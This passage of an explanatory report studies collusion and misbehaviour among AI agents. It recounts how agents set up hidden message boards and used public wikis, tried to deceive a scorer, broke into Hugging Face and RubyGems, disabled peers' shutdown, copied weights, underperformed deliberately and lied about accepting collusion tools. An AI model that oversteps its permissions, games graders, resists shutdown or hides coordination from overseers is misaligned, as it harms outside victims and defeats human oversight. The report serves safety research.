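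The behavior of the other nine agents is better evidence about conversion. Over the ten runs of the third study, they committed 39 crimes in total, or about 0.4 per agent per run, compared with about 23 per run for Anchor. Living beside a violent agent with the same weights did not make them violent on any large scale. But Hyland-Wood and colleagues ran no comparison without Anchor, so they can't tell how many of the 39 crimes its example or attacks provoked.

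Blocking crimes worked where penalties failed. In the first two studies, a rule that refused every criminal action kept crime at zero in all eight runs, stopping 124 attempts, 109 of them by Anchor. The rule's design nearly guarantees that result, and the researchers had a stake in it, since two of them designed the protocol behind the rule and all three designed the system of rules that runs on it. They did register their plans in advance and publish every run. In one run that allowed a limited number of crimes of each kind, agents that had used up their allowance for intimidation switched to punching, so a block has to cover every harmful action.

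The fourth study split the agents between three organisations, one of which kept the only record of events and decided which actions to allow. When the researchers programmed that organisation to cheat, it let through all 71 of Anchor's crimes and upheld all 55 of its own false reports against innocent agents. When each organisation checked every action for itself, the same cheating led to no crimes and no false convictions. The agents did little to protect themselves from the cheating organisation. They kept filing complaints that had no effect, and none proposed expelling a member of that organisation.

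## Experiments on collusion between agents

The organisation let Anchor's crimes through because researchers had programmed it to cheat. Other experiments have tested whether agents will choose to help each other in this way, and how much more harm they do together than separately.

### What collusion needs

To collude, agents need aims they can pursue together and a way to find each other. They also need either a channel for planning or a guess they all happen to share about what the others will do. Each agent needs a reason not to pull out or report the others.

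Copies of one model can arrive at the same guess with almost no effort. For example, 18 of 30 Claude agents gave their branch the same name without arranging it. An agent that wanted to find its copies could start by looking where it would have left a message itself. But copies can only coordinate this way using what they all already know. If one instance discovers that a monitor has stopped working, it needs a channel to tell the others.

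A persistent goal comes from the weights, so every copy of a model is likely to have it, but an aim that comes from a task belongs only to the instances with that task or a similar one.

A misaligned instance can easily find partners if every copy shares its goal, but finding them is much harder if misalignment is rare and independent across instances. If one in 1,000 instances is misaligned, a misaligned instance that approached others at random would contact an average of 999 aligned ones before it found a partner, and any of them might report it. In the earlier example where failures cluster on bad days, 1.1% of instances fail on such a day, so it would contact only about 90 aligned ones. Correlation therefore makes collusion easier as well as making joint failures more likely.

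It is less clear that copies have a reason to cooperate with each other. The earlier argument from decision theory would give them a reason, but the agents in Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemma defected against each other even though they made similar choices.

### Drexler's argument

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) argued that operators can prevent collusion by design. He suggested putting questions to several highly capable AI systems that nobody fully trusts, with some proposing answers and others looking for faults. An obvious objection is that the critics would hide faults in the proposers' answers.

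According to Drexler's *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, collusion is easier when the participants are few, have similar histories and objectives, and can communicate freely. It also helps if their plan can survive some defections, if they can observe each other's repeated decisions, and if they all know that these conditions hold. An operator can reverse most of these conditions and often has other reasons to do so. For instance, different critics catch more errors than identical ones. A fixed model that answers each question with no memory of earlier ones gives more stable results, and it also cannot build up a tacit agreement with a partner.

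Much of the argument depends on a single defector being able to expose a deception. Suppose a deception needs 100 reviewers to stay silent, and each has a 5% chance of exposing it. All 100 stay silent only 0.6% of the time if they decide independently, but 95% of the time if they are copies that always decide alike.

The usual reply to Drexler is that copies can coordinate in this way without sending messages. Drexler does list similarity among the conditions that help collusion, but this means his argument applies only to operators who use different systems. An operator who has to use copies can count them all as one reviewer and limit communication between them.

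A more ambitious reply is that highly capable systems could collude without being copies of one another. If they could predict one another well enough, they might all see that cooperating against the operator would benefit each of them, despite their different goals. Drexler calls the claim that such systems will inevitably collude ill-founded. Experiments on current models can't settle the question, because the reply concerns systems that can predict one another far better than current models can.

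His argument also assumes that someone has set up the systems to check each other. Like the theorems about voting, it doesn't apply when instances do separate jobs. A large population hinders collusion only if most of its members have to join in or keep quiet.

### Offers of a secret channel

*Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) tested whether agents accept a tool for colluding when they are free to decline. Four agents played one of two games. In Liar's Bar, players lay cards face down, say what they are, and may challenge the previous player's claim. In Cleanup, they gather apples from an orchard that stops producing unless somebody cleans the river. One agent was offered either a private channel to another player or secret hints for the two of them. The offer described the tool as secret and unfair to the others. An agent that accepted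 had to name a partner, and the tool worked only if the partner also agreed.

Ten of the 12 models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, always refused. Most models still accepted when the instructions no longer told them to maximise their score, though GPT-4.1 then accepted the hints only 14% of the time.

Bluffing is part of Liar's Bar, so a model might reasonably treat a channel offered by the game's designer as part of the rules. The results partly supported this. When the offer no longer mentioned the designer, GPT-4.1 accepted the channel only 52% of the time and the small Qwen2.5-7B never did, but most of the models that had accepted before still did so nearly every time. Raising ethical concerns in the offer reduced acceptance much more, to 16% or less among the larger models.

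The refusals also depended on wording. When the offer kept the channel private and exclusive but did not mention unfairness, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it every time and Qwen2.5-72B accepted it 58% of the time. Zeng and Rudzicz then repeated the offer with four newer models, sometimes adding that an outside evaluator could inspect the decision. The table gives the percentage of offers each model accepted.

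| Model | Unfair wording, no evaluator mentioned | Unfair wording, evaluator can inspect | Neutral wording, no evaluator mentioned | Neutral wording, evaluator can inspect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.5 | 10 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100 | 20 | 100 | 82 |

Claude Sonnet 5 also refused when the prompt said that the evaluator could *not* inspect its decision, so mentioning an evaluator was enough to make it refuse. A misaligned agent that wanted a partner would have no reason to mention an evaluator or to call its own offer unfair.

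Zeng and Rudzicz continued some of these runs and asked the models whether they had accepted the tool. When the observer could check the record, every model that had accepted the tool admitted it. When the observer could see only the model's own report and accepting carried no penalty, Claude Sonnet 5 denied it in all 15 runs and GPT-5.5 in 7 of 15, while Claude Opus 5 never did. Sonnet 5 also denied accepting a fair version of the tool, so a wish to hide collusion can't fully explain its denials.

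Agents willing to collude could still fail to find a partner. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 accepted every offer of secret hints, but at least 95% of the time they nominated Claude Sonnet 4.5 as their partner. Claude refused, so at most 5% of their offers led to a working alliance. A mixed population may therefore have some protection against collusion while some of its models refuse invitations.

The games themselves used only small open models, which used the private channel effectively. In Liar's Bar, the partners' rate of challenging other players fell from 98% to 31%, and their average score rose from about 10 points a game to 32. Nearly three-quarters of their private messages included a promise not to challenge each other, and the fall in challenges suggests they mostly kept these promises.

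### Fixing prices

Agents may collude even when no one offers them a tool for it. Anthropic had three to eight agents compete as sellers with the same wholesale costs, each trying to maximise its own profit. In such a market, buyers go to the cheapest seller, so rivals should undercut each other until prices are close to cost. With a private channel between them, the agents began colluding almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round.

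When Anthropic removed all direct channels, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public listings board. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, but matching prices alone don't prove it. Fierce competition would also bring prices together, though close to cost, and Anthropic doesn't report how far above cost the agents' prices stayed. If they stayed well above it, the agents were using the public prices to coordinate as they could have through a private channel.

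Training can make agents more or less likely to collude. The Cooperative AI Foundation describes how Claude formed illegal cartels, lied and threatened rivals in Vending Bench Arena, a test in which models run competing vending-machine businesses. Anthropic attributed this to training for business tasks and training to resist hostile agents. When it left that training out for Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared.

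### How much a channel adds

In *When AI Agents Collude Online*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2025) simulated a social network with 100 ordinary users and ten fraudsters, all run by language models, and compared fraud with and without a private channel between the fraudsters. The prompt told the fraudsters to get as many users as possible to send money, and they could recognise each other's posts. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether agents would start to collude, but it does isolate the effect of a private channel on agents that already aim to. Fraudsters run by DeepSeek-R1 cheated 17% of the users without the channel and 41% with it.

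Fraudsters running R1 often targeted the same person. Of their victims, 41% had been in private contact with at least two of them, compared with 6% for fraudsters running DeepSeek-V3, which cheated far fewer users. Most models were poor at fraud even with the channel, and several cheated only 2% to 6% of users.

Ren and colleagues also varied the malicious share with V3. Ten fraudsters cheated 12 of 100 honest users (12%), 15 of 200 (7.5%) and 7 of 500 (1.4%). Doubling the number of honest users from 100 to 200 did not reduce the number of victims, and the increase from 200 to 500 only roughly halved it. When the researchers multiplied both groups by ten, the fraud started more slowly but reached nearly the same share of users, 16.5% compared with 18%. These figures are rough, since what seems to be the same set-up with V3 gave 11%, 12% and 15% in different parts of the study.

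The honest majority could protect itself fairly well. A monitoring agent that banned suspicious accounts cut the share of users V3 defrauded from 15% to 3% without banning any honest user. That share fell to 2% when all the ordinary users warned each other about fraud, and nearly as low when only half did. Warning labels were less effective, although they reduced the total number of victims. V3 succeeded slightly more often in the private conversations that carried them.

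A communication channel seems to help less when agents can easily divide the work. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and had them search 15 open-source projects for security flaws, while separate agents each searched an assigned part of the code. It compared the two methods by the number of tokens (fragments of text that a model processes) they used, so the results don't directly compare 45 cooperating agents with 45 separate ones. With Claude Mythos Preview, the cooperating agents found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, or about ten per million, while the separate agents found 21 using 6.5 million, or about three per million. But roughly half of the flaws the cooperating agents found were outside the core code, where the separate agents weren't allowed to search. Within the core code, the two methods found about as many flaws per token.

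Cooperation therefore did not clearly make the agents more efficient, though it did lead them to different flaws. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches. The Cooperative AI Foundation expects coordination to help more in a real attack, because many agents can act before defenders respond and one agent can tell another what to look for.

### Models that protect other models

In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz tested whether models protect one another without being asked. Every model they evaluated did, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The models put deliberate errors in their answers, disabled shutdown processes, pretended to comply, and copied another model's weights to safety.

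If models protect each other in real deployments, copies with different tasks might still share the aim of keeping each other running. An earlier Google DeepMind study found that models almost never schemed to preserve themselves unless the prompt stressed the importance of completing a goal. Dawn Song, who led the new study, says in Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) that her team's prompts contained no such language.

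Critics doubt that the behaviour amounts to loyalty. In Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders*, John Dickerson of Mozilla.ai points out that models learn from human writing and humans tend to protect each other, so the models may only be imitating them. Others suspect that the models recognised they were being tested. Duke University's *I'm sorry Hal, I can't say that* (2026) suggests that safety training may have generalised too far, so that a model trained not to cause harm treats deleting another model as harm. Yujin Potter, one of the researchers, replied that the term "peer-preservation" describes an outcome without implying a motive.

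A model's motive for blocking another model's shutdown affects what to expect from it next, even though the shutdown fails either way. A model that imitates loyal colleagues from stories would protect whichever model the situation presents as a friend, and would probably have no further plan. Fortune reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism for a model with which it had a good history. Both an imitator and a real ally would do this, so the experiment doesn't show which motive Gemini had.

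*From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* found less uniform behaviour in a controlled comparison of four models, which fell into three groups. One group complied fully with shutdown, but mentioning a peer raised GPT-4o's rate of preserving itself from 1% to 43% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 2% to 83%. Song warned that a monitoring model that protects its peers would not report their failures, which would defeat any system that uses AI to oversee AI.

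### Copies with conflicting tasks

Copies of a model can also sabotage each other. Anthropic asked three instances of the same Claude model to rewrite one program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about each other. It ran the experiment 120 times for each model tested, for up to four hours per run. The instances soon assumed that somebody was deliberately obstructing them. They disabled each other's accounts, ran programs that kept shutting down the others' work, and disguised harmful code as another agent's.

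Shared weights evidently don't ensure a shared aim. Each of the three instances got its aim from its task, and the weights only made them pursue those aims in the same aggressive way. If misaligned instances in a large population were each cutting corners to finish a separate task, they might get in each other's way just as badly. By contrast, the agents that attacked Hugging Face were all trying to get answers to the same kind of test, and they cooperated through a hidden message board.

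This kind of conflict may not protect operators for long. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent locking the others out or never settled, but 98% of runs with the more capable Mythos 5 ended in a truce. In some of those runs, one agent locked the others out before relenting. In many of the successful runs across models, the agents apologised, removed their harmful code and asked for a human to step in, which is what an operator would want.

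Several groups of Mythos 5 agents instead settled the conflict themselves by holding a contest between the three versions of the program, and the losers abandoned the tasks their users had given them. The agent working in Rust looked for performance measures that would seem neutral but favour its own language. No user had agreed to any of this. An agent that can resolve a conflict with its rivals by abandoning its instructions could presumably make other agreements too, so better cooperation between agents may remove an obstacle to collusion.

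### Groups that behave worse than their members

A group can also escape its operators' control without any of its members intending it. Agents are corrigible if they accept correction and shutdown. The Cooperative AI Foundation cites work by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond showing that individually corrigible agents can be incorrigible as a group. In a hypothetical case, two agents each stop when told to, but each also has the job of restarting the other. An operator who shut them down one at a time would never get both to stay off.

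The Foundation also cites Shen and colleagues, who found that organisations of AI agents often behaved less ethically than the same model did on its own. One possible reason is that dividing a job can leave each agent with a part that looks harmless. Makins and colleagues showed that a monitor that checks each agent's record separately fails to catch a harmful task split among several agents. A company that tested its instances one at a time could measure a misaligned fraction of zero and still have a group that does harm or can't be stopped.

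## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents caused harm by attacking Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. Nobody had told them to attack, and OpenAI had intended to prevent them from communicating at all.

Two detailed accounts of the attack appeared on 26 August: a technical report by OpenAI and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). For the second, OpenAI let three outsiders work on its premises for six days, two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They reconstructed events from more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and also had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning.

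### Message boards in May and June

OpenAI's agents had been leaving each other messages since May. OpenAI runs them in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that often have no internet access. Agents sometimes need to install software, so OpenAI let them fetch it from an internal package store that they all shared. On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a protein-database file that it could not reach. It reasoned that another agent might have the file and left a note in the store asking for it. The next day, other agents found such notes and began adding their own. By 26 May, agents had found a way to reach the internet through the store, partly by using information from these notes.

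OpenAI missed several chances to act. An internal team saw an agent using the message board in late May. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to a test in which agents were using the store as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July, the agents used the store so heavily that it crashed. OpenAI rebuilt it, which wiped the messages, and restarted its tests on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the crash did not know about the board or how much it mattered.

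Wiping the board did not undo what the models had learned while using it. Most of the agents in the later attack ran a research model that OpenAI had trained during this period. OpenAI reviewed one of that model's training runs and found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed about level, but serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, had risen sharply. The model also increasingly probed its surroundings, and training sometimes rewarded it for what it got that way. One agent, asked to recreate a piece of software, broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received the reward. These early tasks had little to do with hacking, so the habit was not specific to the July test.

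### From an impossible task to an attack

The July test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called the flag. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into through the intended flaw, and no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the tasks (22%). OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on them, some with enough budget to run for days.

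On the evening of 8 July, an agent that later named itself PHASEONE10841 was stuck. It had worked out that the flaw in its program could never reveal the flag, because the program discarded the output of the flawed part. It had also noticed traces of other agents in the package store, and it posted a request for ideas where they might see it. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had taken part.

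The agents soon found a way to work out the flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that the automatic scorer would also check whether they had used the intended flaw. OpenAI's version did not check this, so they could have got full marks by submitting the flags they had. Instead, they spent days trying to deceive the scorer. They tried to replace the target programs with easier ones, alter the records of their own actions and interfere with the scoring.

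The attack grew out of this work because some agents thought data on Hugging Face might show how the scorer worked. On 10 July, one of them found working Hugging Face credentials that their owners had left exposed online, and posted them on the board. Early the next morning, the same agent found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers. After another agent reproduced the method, hundreds dropped their other projects and joined in.

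According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own commands on 41 server processes at Hugging Face, copied some private data and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July and disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI did not link the break-in to its own agents until 20 July.

The attack probably did not need 700 agents. One agent found the credentials and the first way in, and another was the first to run commands on the servers. Wijk and colleagues do think that the agents on the board worked together to reach some goals in their wider cheating projects that even a very long-running agent probably could not have reached alone. For the attack itself, the minimum number may have been closer to ten than to 700.

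### A few percent or more than 90%

The share of agents that joined the attack depends on which agents one counts.

| Agents counted | Number | Share that joined the attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All agents launched | tens of thousands | a few percent |
| Agents that took part in the board by 13 July | about 1,200 | about 58% |
| Agents already on the board for at least four hours before the attack, and still active | 533 | over 90% |

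OpenAI withheld the exact number of agents launched. The attackers were 3.5% of the total if it was 20,000 and 1.4% if it was 50,000. A company planning an identical test could use this rate to predict the number of attackers. But the rate does not show that the other agents would have refused, because most of them never saw the board. If the next test made the board twice as easy to find, the number of attackers might double with no change to the model.

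The 533 agents did have the opportunity, so their rate estimates how likely an agent is to join once it has found the group and the group has begun an attack. Some of them may have taken part only briefly, however. The 58% figure falls in between partly because it includes agents that had stopped running before the attack began.

The timing also rules out independent failures. The share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% during 11 July, after one of them confirmed a way in. If each agent had decided separately whether to attack somebody, the attacks would have been scattered over different days and targets.

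### Why they joined

Wijk and colleagues had an AI model label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Most agents had several:

- 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it.
- 89 wanted a solution to their task or records of other agents' attempts.
- 66 wanted credentials or computing resources that might be useful later.
- 44 were exploring to see what they could find.
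- 25 had an assignment from another agent or were filling a role in a shared project.
- 25 hoped to reset the program they were supposed to break into.
- 21 cited helping their peers or strengthening the group.

The investigators did not have time to check the labels closely, so small differences mean little, but the gap between 97 and 21 is probably real. Nearly all the agents expected to gain something for their own task. They all faced the same scorer, so a general way to fool it would have helped every one of them. Agents with different tasks therefore had a shared aim, unlike the Claude agents that sabotaged each other.

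In a sample of transcripts that Wijk and colleagues checked for signs of confusion about what OpenAI wanted, the attacking agents often acknowledged that their actions were outside the task, and none concluded that the attack was part of it. One agent noted that hacking outside systems was out of scope, then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." By this report's definition, such agents were acting knowingly, not simply confused, and belong in the misaligned fraction.

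### Coordinators and volunteers

About ten hours after the board opened, PHASEONE10841 met an agent with the same task and a much larger budget, and passed on its notes. This successor became the main organiser of the cheating projects. It gave other agents 196 assignments, about a tenth of all assignments between agents, according to SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*. Those agents often passed work on, and of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had at some point received work that traced back to the successor.

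Other agents coordinated the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators' AI analysis identified 11 as the most important. All 11 had stopped by early on 12 July, when a large share of the agents on the board ended at the same moment for unknown reasons. The attack then slowed considerably. The slowdown may not show that removing a few hubs can disable a group, because many ordinary agents had also stopped and the attack had revealed little about the scorer. The remaining agents still took administrator control of OpenAI's package store on 13 July.

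The agents' coordination was often poor. One agent announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object before going ahead. Any agent could post under any name, and on 13 July one admitted it had accidentally impersonated another and set off an action. At least 19 agents then adopted cryptographic signatures, as Lamport's generals do, and sent 429 signed messages. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

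Some experiments could make an agent fail its own task. For example, some agents tried to crash the programs they were supposed to break into, to see whether an easier version would load. Others left behind a small program that would report on the scorer after they had finished. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and pressured them to take part. One volunteer had to accept "permadeath". Another was reluctant to waste its remaining budget but decided to keep its promise because the information would be valuable to many others.

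Many volunteers may have given up less than it appears, because they had already seen the flag that the group had worked out and believed the scorer would disqualify them for it. One reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." But the agent that first proposed leaving a program behind removed its own just before submitting its answer, because it thought the risk to its score was too high. Even so, Wijk and colleagues did not notice agents taking advantage of the others' work without contributing. Operators may not be able to rely on self-interest to break up such a group if many members believe they have nothing to lose.

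### Refusals and silence

Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that refused to take part after recognising that another was uploading malicious data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) mentions several that walked away and quotes one calling the attack "clearly unethical. We won't." Up to about 50 of the 533 agents did not join, but these can't all be counted as refusals because some may have been busy with other projects.

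More often, an agent objected to one step and continued with the rest. One would not restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, which it saw as an ethical risk, but it kept using stolen access. Another asked the board for consent to email the owner of a private dataset, but dropped the idea after a different agent vetoed it as manipulation of a real person. These agents applied their scruples to particular tactics but not to the attack as a whole.

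No agent alerted a human. An AI search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered doing so. Some decided that reporting wasn't part of their task, and some saw no way to do it. Others raised their concerns on the message board, which they treated as an authority.

The agents' silence counts against Drexler's argument that a large group struggles to collude because any member can expose it. If each of the 1,200 agents had independently had even a 1% chance of alerting someone, the chance that all would stay silent would have been about six in a million. Either each agent's chance was much smaller than 1%, or something kept them all silent together. The design of the test may have done so, since it gave them no obvious person to tell. An operator could provide a reporting channel and instruct agents to use it, but we can't tell from this case whether they would.

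### Common cause, selection or subversion

There is strong evidence for a common cause. About 95% of the attackers ran the same research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, 93% came from the 22% of tasks that no OpenAI model had solved. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. OpenAI also found that agents allowed more reasoning were more likely to join the board.

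Agents also came up with the same ideas independently. PHASEONE10841 set up its board without knowing that other agents had set one up in a different part of the store about five hours earlier. Two agents seem to have invented personal mailboxes independently, also about five hours apart. Newcomers often understood messages that were too terse for an outsider to follow, perhaps because the agents ran on the same or similar models and had similar tasks.

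OpenAI attributes part of this to how it trains its models to delegate work to other agents and exchange information with them through an official tool. It believes that the agents generalised from this to channels it had not approved. One researcher suggested to Wijk and colleagues that the same training might explain why the agents took orders from strangers, but they did not have the remit to investigate it.

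Standing instructions may matter as much as training. In preliminary tests after the attack, OpenAI gave its models the instructions and surrounding software from its products, and their tendency to break into outside systems during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. A few paragraphs of text that every instance reads could therefore have prevented many of the failures.

However, a shared model and impossible tasks can't fully explain the agents' behavior. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents and spread the tasks evenly, about 4,400 of them had a task that no model had solved, but only about 1,200 agents reached the board.

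Agents usually found the board while searching the package store for a way around their task, so its members were unusually persistent and mostly looking for a way to cheat. This selection helps explain which agents took part. It also means the 90% rate may not apply to other agents, since one with a solvable task might have read the board and gone back to work.

The board's growth also points to selection. Fifty-three agents posted in the first three hours, but only 23 more did in the next three. Participation rose again when OpenAI launched new batches of agents on 10 and 11 July. If members had been recruiting from the whole population, growth should have accelerated, as it does in an epidemic with R above 1. The board could influence only the agents that came to it, and their number depended largely on how many were searching.

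But selection does not explain what the agents did after they arrived. The 533 had been on the board for hours before the attack, and most had been working on other ways to cheat. Within a day, hundreds of them went from wanting to fool a scorer to breaking into another company, which is a more serious act.

Their peers made this possible by supplying the credentials, a working method and, in some cases, orders. OpenAI lists four patterns of misalignment behind the incident, one of which is agents adopting goals from one another. In one case, an agent stopped because its task did not permit harm to real systems. Another agent then subverted it by posting "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which the first agent treated as authorisation and continued.

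Most of the influence was probably less direct. Only 25 of the 100 sampled agents had an assignment or a role in a shared project, whereas 97 wanted to know about the scorer. Agents that already wanted to beat the scorer learned of a new way to try from the board. Teaching agents to ignore orders from strangers would have helped with the agent that obeyed "GO", but would do less to stop an agent that reads about a successful break-in and wants what the break-in offers.

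Agents could also influence later agents through material they left behind. On 19 July, agents running a different unreleased OpenAI model found material from the earlier attackers in the package store and used it to regain administrator access, which deleting the first model would not have prevented.

All three explanations seem to be needed. The shared model and the impossible tasks produced many agents that were ready to cheat, the package store brought the most persistent of them together, and their discoveries led the group to attack Hugging Face. To measure how much each contributed, OpenAI would have to run the same agents without the board and show the board to agents with solvable tasks.

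### Limits of the evidence

OpenAI had monitors that read models' reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it did not run them on these tests. It had also switched off safeguards that its products use, in order to measure what the models could do, so the attack rate is a poor guide to the rate among customers' agents. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI has since made the monitors better at detecting the kinds of behaviour seen in the attack.

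The main model was also unusual in that OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and never intended to release it. OpenAI has since blocked access to the model, so the investigators could not run it to test their explanations. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI has not published the prompt it gave the agents, though Wijk and colleagues report that the agents were clearly instructed to use only the intended flaw.

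Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. They found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an attacker had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description, and Sol's summary did not make clear that the description was deceptive. A second instance reviewing the case suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, since the other agents on the board had approved the submission. Goel and colleagues found a similar leniency in models that graded answers from models like themselves.

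The investigators saw no sign that Sol had lied to them, but they could not rule it out. The counts of rare events, such as agents refusing or thinking of alerting a human, are the most uncertain because a few missed transcripts could change them. The total of about 1,200 on the board is more reliable because OpenAI found those transcripts with a simple text search. Agents had falsified entries in at least 7% of the transcripts, but all the cases the investigators found were small and obvious tests.

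OpenAI also set the scope of the outside investigation and could remove confidential details from the report. Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. The details it withheld include the number of agents launched, so nobody outside the company can calculate the lower of the two rates exactly.

### What OpenAI changed in training

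OpenAI says more of its graders now assess how a model completed a task as well as whether it did. They reward a model for recognising that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping safely. OpenAI is also building exercises that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. Other exercises teach models to stay within their original permissions during long tasks, even if they find exposed credentials or other agents try to persuade them to go further.

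OpenAI now requires monitoring of models' reasoning in all training and testing that involves tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It also plans to set levels of misconduct at which it will intervene in a training run, before training reinforces the behavior further.

Rewarding agents for stopping should reduce the number that look for ways to cheat, and the exercises on distrust should weaken the influence of peers. Both methods depend on graders that models can't fool, and the July agents had spent most of their effort on fooling one. A model with the same habits might learn to satisfy the new graders without becoming more willing to stop when nobody is grading it. OpenAI says it is also working to reduce behaviour that exploits weaknesses in graders, and the rest of the new training depends heavily on that work.

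## Other incidents and misbehaviour rates in deployed agents

OpenAI's agents began misusing other people's websites in May 2026, two months before they attacked Hugging Face. Agents running Anthropic's models also broke into real systems that year. In some of these cases the agents worked together, and in others separate instances made the same mistake without contact. Almost all the evidence comes from training and testing, and companies have published much less about how often agents misbehave in ordinary work.

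### Answers shared on public wikis

In May and June, OpenAI agents turned DseWiki, a dormant German wiki for programmers, into a message board. They had web-research tasks with a time limit, and they left each other answers and advice on getting around OpenAI's restrictions. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) puts their number in the thousands. According to Willison's *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (2026), the agents began posting links on 24 May, a human moderator removed the links on 2 June, and the agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June. When they noticed that someone was deleting pages, they made backup copies in places the deletions would reach last.

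The agents were acting jointly, since they gained from the wiki only by using what others had posted. They did this in public, but for three months nobody outside OpenAI seems to have recognised it, and the moderator had treated the posts as spam. After the Hugging Face attack, the Nightingale Collective, a group of independent researchers, looked for other agents on the internet. They asked an AI model what kinds of sites an agent with restricted web access could still write to, then searched those kinds of sites. ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* reports that 98.5% of the nearly 17,000 agent edits came from Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI often uses. The wiki had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade.

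The researchers published their findings on 4 September. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters wrote about it, and that unnamed employees said they had known for weeks.

Other researchers soon found more websites that the agents had reached. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, reports that agents edited a teacher's chemistry wiki nearly 30 times and used text-sharing sites to exchange more than 100 messages about a task on cancer statistics in Iowa. The investigators who spoke to Reuters gave different totals for the number of sites, all above ten.

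Willison suggests that so many agents may have found the same obscure wiki because training had taught the model where to look, so later instances started out knowing about it. If he is right, the agents gathered there because of their shared training, and deleting the wiki would not have stopped them from looking for a meeting place. OpenAI has not said whether this happened.

### The RubyGems flood

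On 11 and 12 May, agents uploaded more than 2,000 packages to RubyGems, which distributes software written in Ruby. The maintainers had to suspend new sign-ups for about four days. According to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agents Linked to RubyGems Campaign That Gained RCE on RubyDoc Servers* (2026), the agents used many of the packages to collect public information from UK local government websites, probably for a research task. They did this by running their own code on a related documentation site's servers. They also tried to steal users' access keys. Willison's *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (2026) says it is unclear whether they succeeded. Another 83 packages followed on 18 June.

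The maintainers noticed the flood as it happened, but nobody publicly attributed it for four months. Security researchers were puzzled that anyone would go to such trouble for information that was already public. On 11 September, the Nightingale Collective linked the packages to OpenAI. Hundreds had "oai" in their names, and the June agents had fetched 49 of the same files as the agents on the German wiki. *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes OpenAI confirming that its agents had used RubyGems "to carry out benign tasks and retrieve public information". The Collective understood from people in the RubyGems community that OpenAI had never told them. Willison points out that OpenAI either could not find the attack in its own records, even after two similar cases, or knew about it and did not warn the victims.

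It is harder to tell whether these agents worked together. The published figures count packages, not agents, and one agent could have uploaded hundreds. The researchers call the agents a swarm because their behaviour was so similar to that of the agents on the wiki. But similar names, methods and files could also come from many separate instances of one model working on similar tasks. Either way, a flood of uploads like this can shut down a service's sign-ups.

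### Test runs that used each other's accounts

The *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise by seven models. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking. In ten runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Claude Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35 (3%). In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer, who refused to accept the code.

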